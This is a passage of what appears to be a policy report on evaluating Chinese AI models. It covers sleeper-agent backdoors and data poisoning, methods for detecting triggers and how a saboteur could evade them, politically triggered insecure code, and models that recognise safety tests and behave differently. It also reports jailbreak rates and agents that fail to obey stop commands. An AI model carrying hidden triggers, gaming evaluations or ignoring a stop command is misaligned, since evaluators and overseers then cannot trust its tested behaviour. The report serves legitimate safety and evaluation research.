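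Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The triggers still worked afterwards, especially in the largest models. Training against bad behaviour sometimes made a model respond more precisely to its trigger, which made the trigger harder to find. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it does not show that released models contain backdoors, because the researchers planted these triggers themselves.

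It also assumed that the saboteur controls the training. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an outsider might need very little access. They added poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

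Researchers had generally assumed that a saboteur would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on more data. If the number of poisoned documents needed is instead roughly constant across model sizes, anyone who can get a few hundred pages into a developer's training data may be able to plant a trigger. But producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the study left open whether so few documents could teach a model to sabotage code. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

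Developers in China and the United States both train on text from the public internet, so a third party could plant a trigger in either country's models. If CAISI found one in a Chinese model, the discovery alone wouldn't show that the developer or the Chinese government had planted it.

### Methods that need the weights

#### Reconstructing the trigger

Early methods worked backwards from a suspected behaviour, searching for an input that would produce it. They required a guess about what the trigger looked like. Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models, released in February 2026, doesn't need one. It takes advantage of the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three steps:

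1. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, which may include examples that the saboteur used in training.
2. It looks for phrases that recur in this text.
3. It ranks the phrases by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each earlier word.

According to AI News, the scanner needs the weights and the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. It can't remove a backdoor, so the user's main option is to discard the model. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that produce insecure code when triggered.

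Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) got less encouraging results in an outside test, reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of the memorised text that the scanner relies on. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed phrases, so it could miss a trigger that depends on the meaning of a request.

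#### Probing internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's internal activity. Anthropic built one for its sleeper agents without using the triggers. It recorded the difference in the model's activity between contrasting answers to general questions, such as "yes" and "no" to whether the model was doing something dangerous. It then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity went in the direction of that difference.

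The probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was above 99%. But the probe can only raise an alarm when the trigger is present, so it doesn't help an evaluator who can't find the trigger. It would be more useful for monitoring a deployed model.

Even then, false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches.

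Anthropic also tested the probe on backdoors it had planted itself, and other models may not have the same internal pattern. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal activity along a direction built from Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger.

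That experiment tested control rather than detection, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the other. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the language switch.

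#### Comparing two models

An evaluator who has a model from before and after someone modified it can look for hidden behaviour added in between by comparing the two versions. This is a natural way to check the many altered copies of Chinese models in circulation. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals, and most come from individuals. The method is less useful for checking the original model, because the developer supplies both the base model and the finished one, and a trigger planted early enough would be in both.

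Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with one they assume is clean, which can come from a different model family. They retrain the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject, and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs.

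In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the test prompts expressed that obsession, but those that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out strongly. An evaluator could work out the trigger from those prompts.

The method gave a clear signal for all eight backdoored models, including four that other researchers had made. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant subjects rank at the top, it scored 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings scored 0.16 to 0.31. The evaluator still has to examine the list by hand, and with a cut-off at the top 5%, will have to check about 26 of the 518 subjects even in a clean model.

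The results for real Chinese models were much weaker. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but hardly at all in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, where no relevant subject ranked in the top ten. The smaller DeepSeek model may censor less than R1. Still, a method that works well on planted triggers may work poorly on behaviour that a developer trained into a released model.

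Haselhorst and colleagues argue that a saboteur can't evade the method without ruining the backdoor. But when they retrained the Harry Potter model to hide the difference, one version still responded to 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st, just outside the top 5%. A backdoor that works about half the time could still do a lot of damage. However, this version also responded to 8% of the inputs that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing might have exposed it.

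The method also depends on near misses, which a random ten-token phrase doesn't have. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find such a phrase from ordinary prompts. They tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it produces | Tested on triggers planted by others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and tokeniser | Candidate phrases | Yes, with a weak result on one backdoor made by Haselhorst and colleagues |
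| Anthropic's probe | Weights, and a prompt containing the trigger | A warning about that prompt | Not for the 99% result |
| Comparison with a model assumed clean | Weights of both, and computing power to retrain one | A ranking of suspicious subjects | Yes, on four models made by other researchers |
| Comparison with the base model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* | Weights before and after modification | Differences to inspect | No, for the two models described here |

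Researchers planted all of these triggers to study them. A state that wanted to sabotage a model would presumably test its backdoor against the published methods first, so evaluators would probably have lower success rates against a serious opponent.

### Political words and insecure code

The most widely cited evidence of a trigger in a released Chinese model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. The company tested whether irrelevant political details affected the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. It ran the full model from its weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service can't explain the results.

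The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also rated 85 of the answers and agreed with the rating model 91% of the time on which code was vulnerable.

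When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When it described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

The 27.2% figure comes from only 250 answers, five for each of 50 tasks. Of these, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 for the baseline if it also had 250 answers. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 30. With 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline, chance alone would produce about four such differences, and CrowdStrike chose which one to publish.

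The pattern of CrowdStrike's results is better evidence. The company reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement that China bans) all led to significantly less secure code, and the effect is unlikely to have appeared by chance for the subjects most sensitive to the Chinese government. But CrowdStrike didn't publish the rate of insecure code for each description, so outsiders can't check how consistent the pattern is.

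The refusals are more convincing evidence of a trigger. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. This meets the definition of a trigger, though it looks like ordinary political censorship extended to programming.

#### Accident or sabotage

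CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, which affected the code it writes. A simpler possibility is that R1 does worse work when it is also reasoning about whether to help.

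The flaws themselves also suggest an accident. In CrowdStrike's example of a payment program for a Tibetan bank, R1 wrote passwords or other secrets directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced a program that wasn't valid PHP. A saboteur would want the program to run and to contain a flaw they could predict and exploit. They would probably also choose a trigger that was less obvious and more likely to affect the US government. But a small, irregular effect would be easy to deny, so the study can't rule out sabotage.

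#### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest follow-up is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a US government contractor. It compared four newer Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a US federal agency. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 20% and 5% for the other two. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, while Claude's score fell by 18%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* adds that Kimi's code had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models.

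This supports the idea that the named customer can affect security, but it doesn't replicate the Tibet result, because the headline comparison used a different trigger, models and measure. The samples were also small. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 of them because the models refused so often. An even spread over five models and 27 triggers would give only seven or eight scored runs per combination, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. Booz Allen says the models "did not generate backdoors".

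A better-designed test followed in October 2026. The company Hirundo asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for different customers (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). It then ran the programs and attacked them, which is more reliable than asking a language model to judge the code. Programs for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one.

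Hirundo built 190 programs for each contractor. If half of the Chinese contractor's programs were hackable, a 19% increase would bring the American contractor's figure to 59.5%, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 16. The evidence would be stronger if more of the programs were hackable and weaker if fewer were. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. The experiment is useful, but Hirundo sells the alteration, so an independent laboratory should repeat it.

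Luria calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either made. Together, the three studies make it fairly likely that some Chinese models write weaker code for some customers whom Beijing dislikes. They don't show that anyone intended this, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

A government evaluator could settle much of this at modest cost. To detect a rise from 19% to 27% reliably, it would need about 400 answers per customer description if it compared only two, or about 1,000 per description if it compared 120 and corrected for multiple comparisons. It should also ask American models to write code for Chinese state agencies. This would help show whether Claude wrote better code for a US agency because it favours US agencies or because it writes better code whenever a prompt mentions a government.

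### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can act like a hidden trigger that nobody planted, because a model that recognises it is in a test may behave differently. It might learn to do this simply because developers train it on many automatically marked tasks.

In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published a study of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The laboratory adapted a test from Anthropic, which puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness. According to the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, GLM-5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, and the researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment.

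*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had scored close to zero only a few months earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, so this isn't unique to Chinese models, and the American reference models may be affected more.

Different levels of awareness can make equally dangerous models look unequal. Suppose every model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If the scores above are the shares of runs in which each model suspects one, the evaluator would measure these rates:

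| Model | Suspects a test | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 5.6% |

The evaluator would conclude that Claude was three times as safe as DeepSeek, although in this example they behave identically when they don't suspect a test. A fair comparison would also report the models' behaviour in runs where they showed no suspicion.

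#### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The 20% and 2% are invented, and experimental results conflict on how large the real difference is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less when researchers added it. In other experiments, adding or deleting remarks about a test in a model's written reasoning made little difference to its behaviour.

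Those remarks are also an imperfect measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic estimated awareness from a model's internal activity and found very high rates of unexpressed awareness, according to a safety document quoted in a forum thread, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. If other models are similar, Neo Research's scores may be too low.

A model may also suspect a test when there isn't one. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs on biology tasks in which Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader", even when none existed. If Kimi K3 always behaved as though someone were marking its work, its conduct in tests would be a better guide to its conduct in ordinary use. Evaluators should therefore also measure how often a model suspects a test during real work. A 60% rate of suspicion in tests would mean much less if the rate in ordinary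 conversations were 55%.

Suspecting that a scenario is fictional isn't quite the same as suspecting a safety test. DeepSeek V4 Pro remarked in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. A model that thinks it is in a story might behave worse than it would in real life, because it is playing a part or thinks nobody can get hurt, and the test would then exaggerate the danger.

#### Effects on the other tests

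IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a policy research institute, distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do, and warns that an aware model may try to look less dangerous in either. The likely errors vary from test to test:

| Test | What an aware model might do | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Hold back | Ability looks too low |
| Science, mathematics and coding | Work harder for the grader | Ability looks higher than in ordinary use |
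| Agent hijacking | Recognise the hostile instruction as part of a test | Agent looks too secure |
| Misuse | Refuse more often | Safeguards look too strong |
| Political questions | Give the answer it thinks the tester wants | Bias could look larger or smaller |

Success in a capability test is still good evidence that a model has the ability, but good conduct in a safety test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, especially if the test is obviously artificial. CAISI's HijackEval, for example, uses emails and documents that a capable model might recognise as invented.

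Making tests more realistic would help, but models are also getting better at recognising tests. If a model's weights are open, an evaluator can also look for a pattern of internal activity associated with tests, suppress it, and run the same test again, using random changes of the same size as a control. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests normally and 60% with the pattern suppressed, while the random changes make no difference, it probably refuses less than 90% of such requests outside tests.

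### What a government can say after finding nothing

No government seems to have published a search for hidden triggers in a foreign model. The benchmarks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report include neither a trigger search nor a test of evaluation awareness. In a joint November report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That joint report has a classified annex, and American agencies may have run searches they haven't made public.

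If CAISI did publish a search that found nothing, the value of the result would depend on how often its method finds triggers that exist. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model contains a planted trigger. A negative result lowers that chance to about 1% if the method finds 80% of such triggers, but only to about 4.5% if it finds 10% of the triggers a skilled saboteur would plant.

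An evaluator can estimate how often its search methods detect hidden triggers without the developer's help. One team plants several kinds of trigger in private copies of the foreign model and retrains other copies on harmless material. A second team then searches all the copies without knowing which have triggers. This gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for the foreign model itself, rather than for research models hundreds of times smaller. Retraining so many copies of a frontier model would be expensive, but the evaluator could reduce the cost by making only small changes to the weights and reusing the copies to test each new search method.

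The published result should name the version of the weights, the method, the kinds of trigger planted and both error rates. "The model has no backdoors" would never be justified. With invented numbers, a justified statement might read:

> We searched the published weights for hidden triggers and found none. In a blind trial on copies of the same model, our method found 32 of 40 planted phrases and 6 of 20 planted triggers that depended on the subject of the request. It raised one false alarm on 20 copies without planted triggers. This result makes it less likely that the weights contain a simple trigger phrase. It does not rule out triggers designed to evade this method, and does not cover the developer's own service.

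## What Chinese and third-country tests add

CAISI and UK AISI belong to allied governments, share software and sometimes publish together, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and an evaluator in China. Chinese institutes have tested American models too, and some of their results reflect poorly on Chinese developers. But the two sides have run comparable tests on few models, and other governments have mostly inspected Chinese apps instead of the models inside them.

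### Chinese tests of American models

#### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute backed by the city's government. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, including five closed American ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The lab tested for seven risks, including hacking, manipulation and self-replication (an agent copying itself to other machines).

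It sorted the results into three zones, using the same limits for every country's models. Green allows routine deployment, yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and red means development or deployment should stop. No model reached red, and all stayed in green for hacking. Most were in yellow for manipulation, and the lab couldn't rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks.

The lab's capability results for DeepSeek R1-0528 resemble what CAISI later found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. R1-0528 tied with OpenAI's o4-mini at 86.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, but scored 50.3% to o4-mini's 61.2% on GAIA, a test of agents that use tools. The lab is Chinese and had no obvious reason to make DeepSeek look weaker than OpenAI, so its results support CAISI's view that DeepSeek's models are better at mathematics than at agent work.

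Not every score is equally reliable. R1-0528 and the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 both score exactly 69.7% on GPQA-Diamond, although R1-0528 is 33 points ahead on AIME. The match may be a coincidence, but the lab took some scores from a public leaderboard and ran other tests itself, so a mix-up is possible.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February 2026, in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested hacking with PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets, and gave each model five attempts per target. The score is a weighted average of four success rates:

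$$\text{score} = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D$$

*A* covers 17 single vulnerable machines, and *B* covers 7 groups of machines, with some safe machines in most groups. *C* covers 5 tasks in which the agent must break into one machine to reach the next. *D* covers 3 targets behind a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests.

| Model | Developer's country | Score | Score with no credit for *D* |
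|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 0.335 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 0.280 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 0.190 | 0.19 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | 0.170 | 0.17 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 0.166 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 0.161 | 0.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 0.153 | 0.09 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 0.063 | 0.06 |
| Grok-4 | US | 0.012 | 0.01 |

The last column is there because the report's text and results table are inconsistent. According to the text, no model got past a firewall, but the table lists one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax. If the text is right, the ranking stays the same but GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen3-max shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.02. The text also describes Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although two others scored lower, and refers to seven models where the table has ten. Some of the text may be left over from an earlier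 version.

The results also show that comparisons between countries depend heavily on which models are chosen. Claude and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.31, more than twice the Chinese average of 0.14. Adding Gemini and Grok lowers the American average to 0.20. The only American models in CAISI's comparisons have been OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which were the two strongest in this test. Grok-4 solved only one of the 17 easiest tasks, possibly because of refusals or a faulty set-up.

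Liu and colleagues also tested manipulation, which CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models don't cover. Each model tried to change another model's opinion and, in a separate experiment, its vote. Claude and Gemini were the most successful at changing opinions (98.8%). ByteDance's Doubao was the least successful at changing opinions (82.2%) but the most successful at changing votes (94.4%). There was no consistent difference between American and Chinese models.

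OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer these models in mainland China. The lab lists the exact version of each model but doesn't say how it got access. If it used unofficial resellers, it may not always have received the model it paid for. Unlike in CAISI's capability tests, the developers' filters were presumably on, which could have lowered the American models' hacking scores.

#### The Beijing institute

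The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has also tested models from both countries. Several of its researchers also work for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models and ranked Anthropic's Claude family safest overall, with DeepSeek and GPT level or close behind.

They put harmful requests to 18 of the models using five jailbreak methods. These are some of the shares that succeeded:

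| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 45.3% |

The percentages fit 1,500 attempts per model, which would mean 4 successes against Claude and 11 against Kimi K2.5. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the two may be equally resistant. The two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 differ far more. Tong and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek weakened the Speciale version's safeguards when it optimised the model for long reasoning.

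CAISI's 2025 jailbreak results were much worse for DeepSeek. Tong and colleagues tested newer models with different jailbreaks, so the two sets of results don't conflict. But their results don't support a general claim that American models are harder to jailbreak, because two of the three worst models in the table are American.

The institute also tested whether agents obey a human command to stop, which none of the published CAISI or UK AISI evaluations of Chinese models covers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed every time, DeepSeek V3.2 failed 33% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2%. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-max are listed at 0.09% and 0.11%, but all the other figures are whole percentages, so these are probably fractions mislabelled as percentages and should read 9% and 11%.

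#### Concordia AI

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it has close ties to organisations it might have to judge. It wrote the risk framework behind the Shanghai tests with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its staff wrote another with employees of Z.ai (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Any scores it gives Z.ai's models therefore need an outside check.

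Its monitoring platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four risks: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. It scores each model's dangerous capabilities and its safety, and tracks a risk index. The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index on record had risen by 31% for hacking and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

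The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell for hacking and for biological and chemical risks. xAI's Grok became sharply riskier on loss of control. In a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

This agrees with CAISI's finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resist misuse better than DeepSeek's, and Concordia has less reason than CAISI to favour American companies. But Concordia doesn't explain in its summary how it accessed the closed models, so filters may account for part of the difference here too.

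Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026. In its August update, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Some of that rise could come from changes to the platform.

#### The industry ministry's benchmark

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is more directly involved in a benchmark that one of its research centres began building in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre was still recruiting companies and experts, so it had no results yet. It also hadn't said whether it would test foreign models.

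The benchmark will cover six qualities (including content safety, privacy and "value alignment") and 31 risks in five categories. China's national standard for AI services also lists 31 risks, some of them political, so the ministry is probably building a test of compliance with that standard. An American model could score badly on such a test because it discusses Tiananmen accurately.

### App inspections and model tests elsewhere

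In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published the results of an inspection of five Chinese AI apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the inspection had two parts, one on how the apps treat users' phones and data and the other on what the models write.

For the first part, inspectors checked each app against 15 indicators, such as whether it collected location data or screenshots. Tongyi failed 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan 9 and DeepSeek 8. The bureau had already checked five ordinary Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat, against 15 indicators that July, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Taiwan Flags Chinese Apps Over Data Security Violations*. Such inspections therefore provide no information about the language model, and a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own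 computers avoids the problems they find in the app.

In the second part, the bureau used ten indicators and found that the models favoured Beijing's positions, avoided words such as "democracy" and could spread disinformation. One of its examples, that China's central government currently governs Taiwan, is false, but another, "Taiwan is not a country", is partly a legal and political judgement.

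The finding of pro-Beijing bias agrees with CAISI's, but the published results don't include rates for the models' answers or a comparison with apps from other countries, so readers can't tell how much worse the Chinese apps were. The bureau also warned that the models could help with attacks that run code on someone else's computer, which many American models can do too.

DeepSeek failed the fewest data indicators of the five apps inspected, but Taiwan had already banned it from government devices in February 2025. Days after the inspection, Taiwan banned Chinese AI systems from all government agencies, according to News On AIR's *Taiwan Bans Chinese AI Systems in Government Over Security Risks* (2025).

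Other countries' restrictions also mostly concern data. The Taiwanese bureau lists the United States, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among those that have issued warnings or bans, and says their main worry is that the apps send personal data to China. *Taiwan NSB Alerts Public on Data Risks* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that one of Germany's data protection authorities asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app. India has banned Chinese apps on security grounds. Most of these governments were judging a different product from the one CAISI tested, so the long list of national bans does not independently confirm CAISI's findings.

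Actual model tests are rarer. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. Estonia's foreign intelligence service has tested DeepSeek's model with questions about the war in Ukraine. South Korea, Singapore and India don't seem to have published a national evaluation of a Chinese frontier model.

EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a university-hosted index from outside the two rival countries, scores models against criteria based partly on the European Union's AI Act. GPT-5.5 scored 76 out of 100, DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 67. As in the Chinese tests, the results don't divide neatly by country.

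### The International Network's joint exercises

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

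In a joint exercise, several institutes test the same model and compare both their methods and their scores. Because the model doesn't vary, this is a good way to measure how much the evaluators influence the results.

The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and two testing programs, UK AISI's Inspect and the Singaporean tool Moonshot, which is unrelated to the company that makes Kimi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says members documented their approaches, discussed how the differences affected the results and debugged the code together. Even close partners need this kind of record, as the unexplained change in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score shows.

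The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant. The same three countries led a third exercise, on agents, in July 2025. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

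The Network has since turned some of this experience into guidance, including a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. UK AISI reports that members finished their first best-practice document in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul. Canada's contribution to a related series argues that evaluators should publish enough information for others to understand and trust a result (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). The contradictions in the Shanghai report and the missing rates in Taiwan's inspection show why this matters.

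China is not in the Network, but there is still some technical contact. Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect for some of its 2025 tests, and CAISI used it for ExploitBench, so evaluators in China, Britain and the United States already share some software. Chinese and Western scientists also sit on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets out principles for testing and deploying AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report co-led by the head of the Beijing institute, calls for coordinated evaluations with comparable results.

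### Models tested in more than one jurisdiction

The table leaves out Kimi K3 because CAISI and UK AISI tested it together. EuroSafeAI is the only evaluator in the table without a link to a government.

| Model | First result | Second result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI: 8 months behind overall | UK AISI: 5 to more than 7 months behind on hacking | Yes that it trails, but not on how far |
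| GLM-5.2 | CAISI: matches Opus 4.6 on hacking | UK AISI: matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks but not on a long attack | Partly |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI: strongest open-weight model on hacking | Japan: more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code | Compatible, but no shared ranking |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI: much easier to jailbreak than American models | Shanghai AI Lab: equal to o4-mini on AIME, behind on agent tasks | Can't tell, different abilities |
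| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI: behind the hacking frontier at release | Liu and colleagues: best of ten models at hacking, ahead of GPT-5.2 | Can't tell, different rivals |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | Tong and colleagues: easiest of 18 models to jailbreak | EuroSafeAI: 16th of 17 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 | Tong and colleagues: Gemini harder to jailbreak | EuroSafeAI: DeepSeek scores higher, 73 to 67 | No, but they measure different things |

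The tests overlap too little to show whether Chinese evaluators would reproduce CAISI's main results. In the table, only R1-0528 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have both a Chinese result and an American or British one, and the two sides did not report the same test for either model. The closest matches are between CAISI and UK AISI, which are also the evaluators least independent of each other.

The evidence is better for the broader finding that Anthropic's models are among the hardest to misuse. CAISI, Concordia and the Beijing institute all found this, despite their different interests. Their results don't support the same conclusion about American models in general, because Google's, Meta's and xAI's models did worse than some Chinese ones in several of the Chinese tests.

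## Making the evaluation impartial

CAISI evaluates Chinese models for a government that wants American models to win. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" among the centre's focus areas. A Chinese ministry testing American models has the same conflict of interest. Either side's results may still be correct, but readers have to trust the many choices behind a score unless the evaluator gives them a way to check.

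### The Secretary's summary and the measurements

When CAISI announced its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements support his claim about American dominance better than his warning about foreign AI. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

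But CAISI had tested only three models from one Chinese company, so its results can't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. The hijacked agents also did their damage in a simulation. Lutnick's statement omitted the researchers' caveat, reported in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, that their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

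The results soon entered the political debate. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped they would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, said the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids", a reference to the Chinese telecoms company that the United States has restricted.

CAISI has since become more careful. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 quote no politicians, and the GLM-5.2 report calls that model's record on safeguards and security "mixed". NIST should make it a rule to publish measurements separately from officials' comments on them.

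### Testing the critics' charges

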